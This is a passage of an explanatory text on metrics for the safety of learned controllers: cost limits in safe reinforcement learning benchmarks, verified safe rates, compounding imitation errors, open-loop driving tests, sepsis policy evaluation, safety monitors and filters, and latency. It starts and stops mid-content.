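Calculating V exactly requires knowing how the machine and its surroundings will respond to every action. Keswani and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate it from recorded data. Their controller, FOCAL, generates several possible actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those estimated to be safe. If none are, it picks the one with the lowest estimated hazard. The researchers acknowledge that this reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because the estimates contain errors.

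### How benchmarks assign costs

Safety-Gymnasium is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing algorithms. In its tasks, robots of various shapes drive to goals, push boxes, press buttons or run. They incur costs for entering marked hazard zones, touching pillars, touching or moving fragile vases, or breaking a speed limit. Some tasks include moving objects called gremlins.

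Researchers often use a cost limit of 25 for these tasks. Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve algorithms and counted an algorithm as safe if its average cost stayed within the limit. Many results were very close to it, because an algorithm that maximises reward under a limit can gain reward by using the whole allowance. With a simulated four-legged robot, their own algorithm achieved a return of 3,232 at a cost of 24.5, and CPPO-PID achieved 3,190 at a cost of 25.3. Only the first result counts as safe, although the costs differ by less than one unit per episode.

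The DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) benchmark tests *offline* learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded episodes without controlling the robot. Keswani and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per task, tested each controller for 20 episodes and divided the average cost by the limit to get a normalised cost. Their limits were 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. The same behaviour can have different normalised costs in papers that use different limits. For example, a cost of 20 is normalised to 2.0 with a limit of 10, which is unsafe, but to 0.8 with a limit of 25.

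Of the eight algorithms compared, only FOCAL and an earlier one, FISOR, stayed within the limit in all 26 tasks. In the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both had an average normalised cost of 0.39, compared with 7.67 for an algorithm that imitated the data. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR, 0.47 against 0.33 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. CPQ also had a low cost in the driving tasks, 0.24, but its average reward was −0.06, below the worst recorded episodes, so it kept the cost low without driving well.

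FOCAL learns from state-by-state safety estimates, but it is evaluated in the benchmark by average cost, which hides a failure in one of the car navigation tasks. Its normalised cost on that task averaged 0.65 across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, one controller must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the permitted amount, while the other two had costs close to zero. The algorithm still counts as safe on that task because its average cost is below the limit.

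Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, present a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It has five kinds of cost:

- Hazards: a fixed cost for hitting a solid obstacle, or a cost that grows as the robot goes deeper into a danger zone.
- Speed: a fixed cost for each step above the speed limit.
- Height: a cost that grows as the robot rises above a threshold, as if under a low ceiling.
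- Contact: a cost for each step in which a forbidden leg touches the ground.
- Boundary: a fixed cost for each step outside the permitted area.

A cost of 25 therefore represents different amounts of danger in different tasks. In one navigation task, the cost of being in a round danger zone is a fixed weight times (1 − distance/radius), so halfway to the centre it is 0.5 times the weight. In a walking task, the formula squares the term in brackets, so the cost is only 0.25 times the weight when a foot is halfway to the centre.

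Tomilin and colleagues trained controllers for 500 million steps from each of ten random starting points and called a controller safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. PPO-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward among safe algorithms in only two. P3O did so in eight but was safe in only 71%. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, was safe in 12%. It stayed within the limit in two of the easiest tasks, so passing those two is weak evidence that an algorithm can avoid danger.

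### Why ending an episode early can lower its cost

The cost return adds up costs until the episode ends, so a robot that falls over early can look safer because it has less time to accumulate them. Suppose a hopping robot breaks the speed limit in 80% of its steps. Over 1,000 steps its cost is 800, but if it falls after 30 steps, its cost is only 24, which meets a cost limit of 25.

Eckel and colleagues observed this effect with a simulated hopping robot whose episodes could end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost return than another algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC, which accounts for episode length, was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. Over the whole of training, however, SAC-LB was more dangerous, with a cost rate of 0.73 compared with 0.17 for TRPO-Lag.

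However, dividing by episode length makes five unsafe steps out of ten count the same as 500 out of 1,000. Another remedy is to add a cost for the event that ends the episode, as CRAX does for falls in its walking task with danger zones. Several other CRAX tasks also end when the robot falls but don't add this cost. Falling still cuts off future rewards, which gives the controller some incentive to stay upright, but this doesn't correct the measured cost of the episodes in which it falls. Reports should therefore list episode lengths next to cost returns whenever the lengths vary.

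Ending episodes early also affects collision counts. If a test stops an episode at the first collision, no episode can have more than one, whereas the delivery robots in Xu and colleagues' tests averaged several per episode. The share of episodes with a collision is easier to compare between the two kinds of test, as long as the episodes would otherwise be the same length.

### Safety during and after training

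A controller can be safe after training even if it caused many violations while learning. Whether those violations matter depends on where it learned. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or under controlled conditions, so they measure only the finished controller. When a robot learns among people, every violation during training happens in the real world. Offline learning avoids new violations, but the recorded data usually include unsafe episodes from an earlier controller.

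Like cost rate and EMCC, the measure that Tomilin and colleagues call *cumulative violation* describes training. It is the average excess over the cost limit during training, divided by the limit. In a task where a humanoid had to run without breaking a speed limit, all four algorithms they compared met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's value was above 1, which means its average excess was larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, but with more violations during training.

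The ranking of two algorithms can reverse depending on whether safety is measured during or after training. In the hardest forbidden-circle task, CPO's longest unsafe runs late in training were shorter than WCSAC's. But CPO's finished controllers had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had a cost of 0.01. A developer who trains in simulation would prefer WCSAC here, but one who trains on a physical robot would also have to consider safety during training.

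### The verified safe rate

All of these measures come from running a controller and counting what happens, so they do not cover situations that did not occur. *Formal verification* instead uses mathematics to establish how a network behaves for every input in a specified region. Corsi and colleagues build on this idea with the safe rate, the share of an input region in which a property holds.

To check that a wheeled robot turns right when it should, a verifier has to compare the ranges of the network's outputs, because the highest output decides the action. Suppose that for some set of sensor readings, the output for turning left lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the output for turning right lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The output for turning right is always higher, so the robot won't turn left for any of those readings. If the ranges overlap, the comparison is inconclusive, so the verifier splits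 the set of readings into smaller pieces and checks each one. If the property holds in 15 of 16 equal pieces and fails throughout the last, the safe rate is 93.75%.

A formal verifier calculates ranges that are certain to contain every possible output, but they can be far too wide. In one comparison by Corsi and colleagues, the true range of an output had a width of 0.0091, and the verifier Neurify gave a width of 11 before splitting the region. Narrowing such ranges takes many splits and a lot of computing time. Corsi and colleagues instead estimate the range by sampling. With 20 inputs, they got a width of 0.0063, which is much closer but too narrow. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, their safe rates were within 1 percentage point of Neurify's and took several times less computing time to calculate. Because sampling can miss a small group of inputs that break the property, the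 method gives an estimate rather than a proof, and they call it semi-formal.

They tracked the safe rate over five training runs of the wheeled robot, alongside its success rate over the most recent 100 episodes. At first the safe rate was high because the robot had not learned the task and mostly stayed near its starting point. It then rose and fell roughly in line with the success rate. Around episode 25,000, the safe rate dropped as the robot began to take shorter routes, while the success rate stayed high. A similar drop occurred with a robot arm, but not in the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart.

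A developer who chose between these controllers by success rate alone could easily have picked one of the riskier ones. The safe rate would have helped, but it ignores how often each input occurs. It can be 99% even if the robot spends a third of its operating time in the 1% of the region where the property fails. It also covers only the properties someone has written down and checks one decision at a time, so a robot that correctly turns right to avoid two obstacles may still run into a third.

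## Decision accuracy and error rate

Decision accuracy compares a controller's decisions with those of a reference, such as an experienced driver or a planning program with plenty of time to compute, whereas the safe rate compares them with written rules.

Accuracy and error rate add up to 100% only if they share a reference and a denominator. If a controller picks the expert's action in 99% of its decisions, its error rate against that expert is 1% per decision. The rate may be lower against an ideal planner, because the expert was sometimes wrong. The share of episodes with at least one error may be close to 100%, because an episode of 1,000 decisions will usually contain at least one disagreement with the expert.

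### Experts, planners and value lost

The simplest form of accuracy is *agreement with an expert*, the share of recorded situations in which the controller picks the action that the expert took:

agreement = (1/N) × Σ 1[π(sᵢ) = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of recorded situations, π(sᵢ) is the controller's action in situation i, and aᵢ is the expert's. For steering angles and other continuous actions, testers instead average the size of the difference between the two actions. Driving researchers often use *displacement error*, the average distance in metres between the controller's planned path and the path the human drove.

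Experts make mistakes, and several actions can be equally good. If a worker stands in the middle of a wide aisle, a robot can pass on either side, but passing on the right counts as an error if the expert went left. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems, lists this penalty on valid alternatives as one reason why accuracy on recordings and results in live tests disagree.

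Testers can also measure a controller's *agreement with a planner*, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, built such a planner for a simulated car crossing an intersection with four other cars. The planner is given every car's exact future movements and improves thousands of candidate solutions over 500 rounds. This takes about six minutes, whereas three of the four learned controllers in the study decide in about 0.05 milliseconds. The planner is therefore too slow to drive the car and is useful only for evaluating controllers.

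Agreement with a planner still treats every disagreement alike. *Value lost*, or regret, measures how much each one matters:

value lost in state s = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking the controller's action a first and then following the best policy. The value lost is the difference between the two, so it is zero if passing left and passing right are equally good. The losses at each step add up to the controller's total shortfall over an episode, provided that testers measure them in the states the controller itself reaches.

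Xie and Liu measured the total shortfall directly, as the difference in average return between the planner and each controller. They ran 20,000 test episodes per method.

| Method | Value lost | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 0.55 | 1 |
| D-DDPG | 9.92 | 26 |
| DQN | 18.40 | 79 |
| FVI | 20.98 | 20 |

DQN lost slightly less value than FVI but collided almost four times as often. Collisions were so rare that they had little effect on the average return, which also depended on keeping to the desired speed and staying far from other cars. Value lost is calculated from that return, so it also barely reflects collisions. The planner used as the reference is also only nearly optimal. With just one car on a conflicting path, RCPI's value lost was −0.15, so it did slightly better than the planner.

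### How errors compound

Most accuracy figures come from an *open-loop test*, in which the controller receives recorded data and its actions do not change what it sees next. In a *closed-loop test*, its actions affect what it sees next. If a car steers slightly too far left in an open-loop test, it still receives the next recorded image, taken from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the same error moves the car nearer the kerb, perhaps to a position that no expert recorded, where its next decision may be worse.

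Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Their result concerns controllers that learn by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J(π) is the controller's expected total cost over an episode, J(π\*) is the expert's, and T is the number of steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the controller's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1.

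The T² comes from multiplying the expected number of errors by the largest loss each can cause. Over T steps, the expected number of errors in the expert's states is Tε. In the worst case, the first error takes the controller into unfamiliar states, where it fails at every remaining step, so one error can add up to T to the loss. The product is T²ε. The loss reaches this amount only if the errors fall at the start of the episode. If they are spread evenly, about half the episode remains after an error on average, and the loss is closer to T²ε/2.

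With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and episodes of 1,000 steps, T²ε is 1,000² / 10,000 = 100. A controller that is 99.99% accurate on recordings could therefore average up to 100 more bad steps per episode than the expert. If each error led to only one bad step, the figure would be 0.1.

The bound is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues point to problems that reach it. In many tasks a good driver can recover from a mistake. They give a second bound for this situation:

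J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. However, ε in this bound is the error rate in the states the controller visits, which cannot be measured from a recording of the expert. Their training method, DAgger, collects the missing data by letting the controller act while the expert labels each state with the action the controller should have taken.

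Later papers reach different conclusions about how serious the problem is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that plain copying can achieve linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the controller uses a single network for all time steps that can represent the expert. If the total reward is on a fixed scale, the loss need not grow with the length of the task. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

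These results are compatible. Foster and colleagues analyse how many demonstrations a controller needs when trained with a particular objective, and they accept that the bound taking ε to T²ε cannot be improved in general. So a tester who has only a per-step error rate on an expert's recordings still cannot rule out the worst case.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may recover from its mistakes better than one trained only by imitation, because its training includes the states those mistakes lead to. But testing it on recordings of another agent's decisions leaves those states out.

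### Accuracy on recordings and actual driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018), researchers trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network size and other settings. They measured steering error on recorded drives and then had each network attempt 25 trips. Among the more accurate half, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the town used for training, one network with an error of 0.0005 completed 60% of its trips, while another with an error of 0.0012 completed 96%.

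The correlation depended strongly on the choice of recordings. It rose to 0.54 when the recorded driver's steering included deliberate disturbances, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras that faced 30 degrees to either side. A sideways view resembles what a car sees when it has turned off course, so these images test whether a network would steer back.

Codevilla and colleagues also measured the share of decisions that missed the expert's steering angle by more than 10% of that angle. In 12 comparisons between networks, the best driver had the lowest error 10 times by this measure and 6 times by squared error. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not improve the correlation with driving quality, even though a mistake at high speed moves the car further.

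Tests of newer systems show the same weak link between displacement error and driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven systems. The one with the lowest displacement error, UniAD at 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score in simulation, 37.7 out of 100. The best driver, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 with an error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation was −0.36, which has the expected sign but could easily be chance with seven systems. (A newer open-loop score, NAVSIM, which also checks for collisions and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.)

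Wang, Jiang and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that may partly explain this. A small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives. Most of those drives are straightforward, so a car that continues as before will usually stay close to the human's path. *DriveE2E* (2025) used more varied traffic and found better agreement between the two kinds of test. The system with the largest displacement error also drove worst, although the order of UniAD and another system, VAD, was not consistent.

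*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving, learned planners did best in open-loop tests and planners with hand-written rules did best in closed-loop tests. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that on the same benchmark, a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every learned planner it tested in closed loop. Part of that advantage may be artificial, because the other cars in the simulator followed rules similar to the winning planner's.

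Open-loop tests are still useful because they are inexpensive, repeatable and can use real traffic. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating their scores as auxiliary indicators, since the tests cannot measure how errors accumulate, interaction with other road users or recovery. A developer can reasonably use them to reject a clearly poor controller, but not to conclude that a controller is safe.

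### A few decisions matter most

Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar steering errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing network's recorded predictions looked much like those of the better network, except for a large, brief error in a turn.

The *criticality* of a decision is how much depends on which action is chosen. It can be measured as the difference in expected return between the best and the worst available action. This difference is small for most steering commands on an empty, straight road, because the car can correct itself a moment later, but very large when a child runs into the road.

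Accuracy averaged over all decisions mostly reflects performance on the easy ones. In an episode with 1,000 decisions, five of them critical, a controller that gets only those five wrong is 99.5% accurate but crashes, while one that makes 50 harmless mistakes is 95% accurate and arrives safely.

Average accuracy can obscure large differences between driving situations and between networks. Codevilla and colleagues compared three networks that chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right in real dashboard videos. Overall, the weakest was correct 78.0% of the time and the strongest 83.3%. In turns, their accuracies were 32.4% and 50.7%, while on straight stretches both were correct about 90% of the time.

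Reporting accuracy separately for turns, crossings and close encounters is more informative than reporting one overall figure. However, evaluators must decide in advance which situations are critical, and a controller may create new ones, for example by letting a car drift towards the kerb on an empty road, which makes an easy decision hard.

### Sepsis treatment

The reference is even harder to choose in medicine. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, notes that doctors still debate the right balance between the two treatments and puts the hospital death rate for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, at over 40%.

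Researchers at Imperial College London used reinforcement learning to build the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. They divided each record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states.

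Agreement with doctors is easy to calculate from treatment records, but high agreement can mean very little. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time. A program that never recommended one would therefore agree with them about 85% of the time, while withholding the drug from every patient in shock.

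Disagreement with doctors does not prove that a policy is wrong, either. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* found that learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas doctors gave them about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The difference persisted when the researchers changed the training method. The policies may have identified an undertreated group. But doctors may also have stopped intensive treatment because a patient was dying and more drugs would not help, and the data might not record that reason. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes more generally that some sepsis decisions are better than others, but a doctor cannot necessarily know which at the time.

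Survival seems a better standard than agreement with doctors, but differences in how sick patients are can distort it. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarises the AI Clinician's main result. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations. This is encouraging, but the sickest patients may need extreme doses and die more often whatever the treatment, so a program that recommended a moderate dose for every patient could show the same pattern.

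*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate what would have happened under a new policy from records of an old one. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, used a common version, *weighted importance sampling*, to compare a learned policy with doctors at 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Each patient gets a weight:

wᵢ = product over time steps of [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

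Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose and μ(a | s) is the probability that doctors would. If doctors choose a dose 20% of the time and the new policy would choose it 60% of the time, that step triples the patient's weight. The estimated outcome is the weighted average

Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Gᵢ is the return for patient i, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy therefore count for more.

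The estimate can become unreliable because the factors multiply. Suppose a policy recommends exactly one dose in each four-hour block, and doctors give that dose half the time. Over 48 hours there are 12 blocks, so only 1 patient in 2¹² = 4,096 would receive the recommended dose throughout, or about four of 17,083 patients. Everyone else would have a weight of zero, so the estimate would depend on those four alone. With policies that choose among several doses at random, fewer patients have a weight of zero, but a handful can still dominate the average.

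The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors gave less fluid to patients who looked better than their blood tests suggested, the low dose will appear to be the reason those patients survived. No calculation can evaluate a treatment that doctors never tried in a given state.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, covers reinforcement learning, models that forecast fluid needs, and models that predict whether fluid will help. One forecasting model, from a study of 3,014 patients, had an accuracy of 77.8%. Predicting how much fluid a patient will need by current practice does not show that the amount is right.

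Researchers have also tested the AI Clinician with doctors, using 24 patient scenarios drawn from past records. They chose half of the scenarios to include cases where its advice matched the original treatment on both drugs or on only one. Such an experiment can show whether advice changes a prescription, but not whether the patient would have lived. None of the sepsis results described here comes from patients treated on a program's advice. A randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients' doctors receive the advice, would provide much stronger evidence.

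### What counts as an error

"Error rate" can refer to at least six quantities, and the delivery robots' log is enough to calculate only two of them.

| Meaning of "error" | What the tester counts | Usual denominator | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Actions that differ from the reference | Decisions | unknown | unknown |
| Violation | Episodes with a contact | Episodes | 6.0% | 1.0% |
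| Failed episode | Episodes without a delivery | Episodes | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| Intervention | Actions that a safety filter replaces | Decisions | no filter | no filter |
| Missed alarm | Violations without a warning | Violations | no alarm | no alarm |
| False alarm | Safe episodes with a warning | Safe episodes | no alarm | no alarm |

Robot A has the lower error rate if an error means a failed delivery, but Robot B has the lower rate if an error means a contact, so either manufacturer could truthfully advertise the lower error rate.

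### Per step, per hour or per delivery

Even with one definition of error, the rate depends on the denominator. If a controller makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 steps and errors are independent of each other, the probability of at least one error in a 1,000-step episode is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 9.5%

An error rate of 0.01% per step and one of 9.5% per episode can describe the same controller. At ten steps per second, that controller makes an error about every 17 minutes.

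The conversion is valid only if the errors are independent. If they come in bursts of ten at the same average rate, a burst begins only once in 100,000 steps, and about 1% of episodes contain one. Testers who have the full log should count the affected episodes directly.

The choice of denominator also changes the comparison between the two robots. Robot A struck two people in 1,000 episodes of two minutes each, or 33.3 hours. Robot B struck six in 1,000 episodes of four minutes, or 66.7 hours.

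| Strikes on people | Robot A | Robot B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 episodes | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3 times as many |
| Per 100 hours | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 times as many |
| Per 1,000 completed deliveries | 2.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 times as many |

Robot B looks worst per completed delivery because it fails more often, and it looks best per hour because it is slow. (With only two and six strikes, chance could account for much of the difference under any denominator.)

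Which rate to use depends on the question. A warehouse that must deliver a fixed number of parcels should use strikes per completed delivery, because a robot that takes twice as long per delivery must run for twice as many hours. A worker who shares the floor with one robot for an eight-hour shift would care more about strikes per hour. An operator can easily lower the hourly rate without making anyone safer, for example by leaving the robot switched on in its dock overnight.

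### Missed alarms and false alarms

Some controllers run alongside a monitor that warns of danger. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, developed one called SMARLA. It uses the future reward the controller predicts for each action to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. It raises an alarm if the estimate, with an allowance for uncertainty, passes 50%.

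*Recall* is the share of violations that an alarm catches, and *precision* is the share of alarms that precede a real violation. In 1,000 test episodes of simulated highway driving, SMARLA caught 40 of 59 collisions, a recall of 68%. Yet the thesis also reports precision and recall of about 97% for the same task.

The higher figures are weighted averages over safe and unsafe episodes, and 941 of the 1,000 episodes were safe. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify all of those correctly and so have a weighted recall of 94.1%. Zolfagharian therefore also reports an average that gives the two groups equal weight, which was about 85% by the fifteenth time step.

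Setting a monitor to warn earlier usually produces more false alarms. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, SMARLA's most cautious setting raised its alarm at step 41 on average and gave 11 false alarms. The middle setting raised it at step 49 and gave 2, and the least cautious raised it at step 57 and gave none. All three warned more than 80 steps before the violation on average, so the delay mattered little. In the highway task, the average warning came only about three steps before a collision, so even a short delay could use up the time needed to brake.

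False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. If 1 episode in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that catches 99% of violations and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe episodes will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Operators may learn to ignore its alarms.

### Interventions by a safety filter

A *safety filter* goes further than an alarm by replacing any action it predicts to be unsafe. Engineers call this run-time assurance. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), a learned controller balances a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a small drone, and chooses how long to wait before its next command. The filter predicts the tilt one step ahead. If the predicted tilt passes a threshold, a conventional backup controller takes over for that step.

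The researchers compared this with a controller that had no filter but paid a penalty in training whenever the same prediction passed the same threshold. Their results table has one column for how often this happened. For the filtered controller, the event counts as an *activation*, because the filter stepped in. For the other, it counts as a *violation*, because nothing did. A separate column gives the share of time steps in which the tilt actually exceeded the threshold. These are the results for the best version of each controller:

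| Machine | Filter: activations | Filter: threshold exceeded | Penalty: predicted violations | Penalty: threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.37% | 0% | 6.21% | 7.95% |
| Pole on cart | 0.04% | 0% | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| Drone | 1.96% | 0% | 35.45% | 35.40% |

The drone's violation rate was 0% with the filter and 35% without it, but these rates don't show that the learned controller still proposed unsafe actions in about 2% of steps with the filter. Predicted violations also differed from actual ones. The penalised controller for the pole had some predicted violations but no actual ones, while the one for the pendulum exceeded the threshold more often than predicted.

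Haroon and colleagues describe the filter's zeros as true by construction, but in their appendix they prove only that, under certain conditions, the backup controller does not increase an overall measure of distance from balance. They note that the tilt itself could still grow temporarily. A measured zero would therefore be better evidence than one inferred from the design.

A filter can also make a poor controller look safe. With the pendulum controller's waiting time fixed at 0.4 seconds, the filter intervened in 80.6% of steps, so the backup was in control for most of them. Reporting the activation rate next to the violation rate reveals this. A rising activation rate can also be an early warning. When the cart was 30% lighter than expected, the system stayed stable, but activations rose to 13.9%.

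### Risk and alerts in aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has a long-established way of reporting both sides of this trade-off. Airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Developers test it on a large set of simulated encounters, once with the system and once without, and calculate the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it

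A near mid-air collision is usually defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose a set of encounters produces 1,000 of these without the system and 80 with it. The risk ratio is 0.08, so the system removes 92% of the risk in those encounters. The remaining 80 can include *induced* collisions, which happen only because an instruction sent an aircraft the wrong way. Analysts count these separately because a system that prevents many accidents can still cause a few.

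Developers report an *alert rate* alongside the risk ratio, because a system could lower its risk ratio by alerting the pilots at every opportunity. ACAS X, a newer family of these systems, accounts for both in its design. Its developers model encounters as a Markov decision process, with a very large penalty for a collision and a small one for an alert, and compute the best instruction for each situation in advance.

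The alert rate matters partly because pilots have to trust the system. Imagine that a second design lowers the risk ratio from 0.08 to 0.06 but alerts four times as often, and that pilots consequently follow 70% of its instructions instead of 95%. If ignoring an instruction leaves the original risk in place, the overall ratios are:

- First design: 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13
- Second design: 0.70 × 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.34

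The second design looks safer in a simulation where pilots always obey, but it would leave more than twice the risk in actual use.

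## Latency

Safety often depends on how long a decision takes, which decision accuracy and error rates do not reflect. *End-to-end latency* is the delay from observation to effect. To measure it, *DaVoS* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the times of both in every decision cycle and subtracting the first from the second. Some systems record the time the computer sends a command instead of the time the command takes effect. Latency calculated this way leaves out any delay in the brakes or motors, so developers should report the omission.

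Latency has four parts:

- Sensing: a camera or scanner captures the surroundings and delivers the data.
- Computing: software identifies objects, and the controller chooses an action.
- Communication: data travel between sensors, computers and motors, sometimes over a network to a remote data centre.
- Actuation: the brakes, motors or pump respond to the command.

Robot B's 120 ms might consist of 30 ms of sensing, 60 ms of computing, 10 ms of communication and 20 ms of actuation. A computer twice as fast would then cut the total only to 90 ms.

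The computing part can contain many steps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded over 200 hours of driving by Pony.ai's self-driving cars. Perception, which finds and identifies surrounding objects, took 74% of the computing time. The cars' laser scanners produced a new scan every 100 ms. When processing a scan took longer than that, the next scans had to wait, and the total response time rose much more steeply.

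### Average, tail and worst-case latency

*Mean latency* is the average over all decisions. *Tail latency* is a high percentile, such as the 95th or 99th, and *worst-case latency* is the longest that can occur. The longest latency measured in a test may be shorter than the worst case, because a later decision could be slower.

If 99% of Robot A's actions took exactly 50 ms and the rest took 400 ms, its mean latency would be 53.5 ms, which doesn't show that some actions are much slower. At ten decisions a second, Robot A makes 1,200 decisions in a two-minute episode, so about 12 of them take at least 400 ms.

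Mean latency over all driving understates the latency in dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues found that self-driving software typically reached its maximum latency in heavy traffic and near-accidents. Close and densely packed objects reflect more laser signals, which gives the software more data to process. In one incident, an SUV crossed an intersection at high speed, and the self-driving car recognised it just in time to brake hard. The researchers concluded that a slightly longer delay would have caused a collision.

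The true worst-case latency is hard to establish. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) explains that modern processors make computing times vary widely, and that a cautious upper limit may describe cases that almost never happen. Designers can instead set a *deadline* for each action and count how often the system misses it. With a 200 ms deadline, Robot A misses at least 1% of its deadlines and Robot B misses none. With a 100 ms deadline, Robot B misses all of them and Robot A misses at most half.

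The pattern of misses matters as well as their number. A *weakly-hard constraint* limits this pattern, for example by requiring that at least 9 of any 10 consecutive decisions are on time, or that no more than 2 in a row are late. Suppose Robot A repeats its last command whenever it misses a deadline. Each of its 12 slow decisions affects a fraction of a second if they are spread over the episode, but if they come in a row, the robot drives for 1.2 seconds, or 1.8 metres, on an old command. Such bursts occurred in the Pony.ai cars, where scan processing overran either a few times by accident or for more than 100 scans in a row, which is over ten seconds.

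Sifat, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety-Performance Metric Enabling Computational Awareness in Autonomous Robots*, set a limit on the probability of a miss:

P(R > τ) ≤ λ

Here R is the response time, τ the deadline and λ the allowed probability of missing it. Their metric penalises a robot's software when the probability of missing the deadline exceeds λ, and rewards better performance only once all safety-critical tasks meet their limits. In their experiments, they estimated this probability by fitting a normal distribution to measured response times. The estimate can be badly wrong when response times have a long tail. If 99% of actions take 50 ms and 1% take 400 ms, the fitted distribution gives a chance of roughly 1 in 80,000 of exceeding 200 ms, but the actual chance is 1 in 100.

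### Latency and decision frequency

A controller's reaction time depends on both its latency and how often it makes decisions. A controller that processes several observations at once can issue a command every 100 ms, with each command based on an image that is 400 ms old. Conversely, a controller with a latency of 20 ms that takes an observation only once a second can fail to detect a person for almost a second.

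The longest time to react to a new event is the interval between observations plus the latency. If Robot B observes its surroundings every 100 ms and has a latency of 120 ms, it takes 220 ms to respond to a worker who steps out just after an observation. Latency doesn't include the wait for the next observation, so testers should report both the latency and the interval between observations.

### Distance travelled before reacting

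Multiplying latency by speed gives the distance a machine covers before its decision takes effect. The table uses the delivery robots' top speed of 1.5 m/s and assumes that both brake at 1.5 m/s², which adds 0.75 m to the stopping distance.

| | Latency | Distance before reacting | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, median | 50 ms | 0.075 m | 0.825 m |
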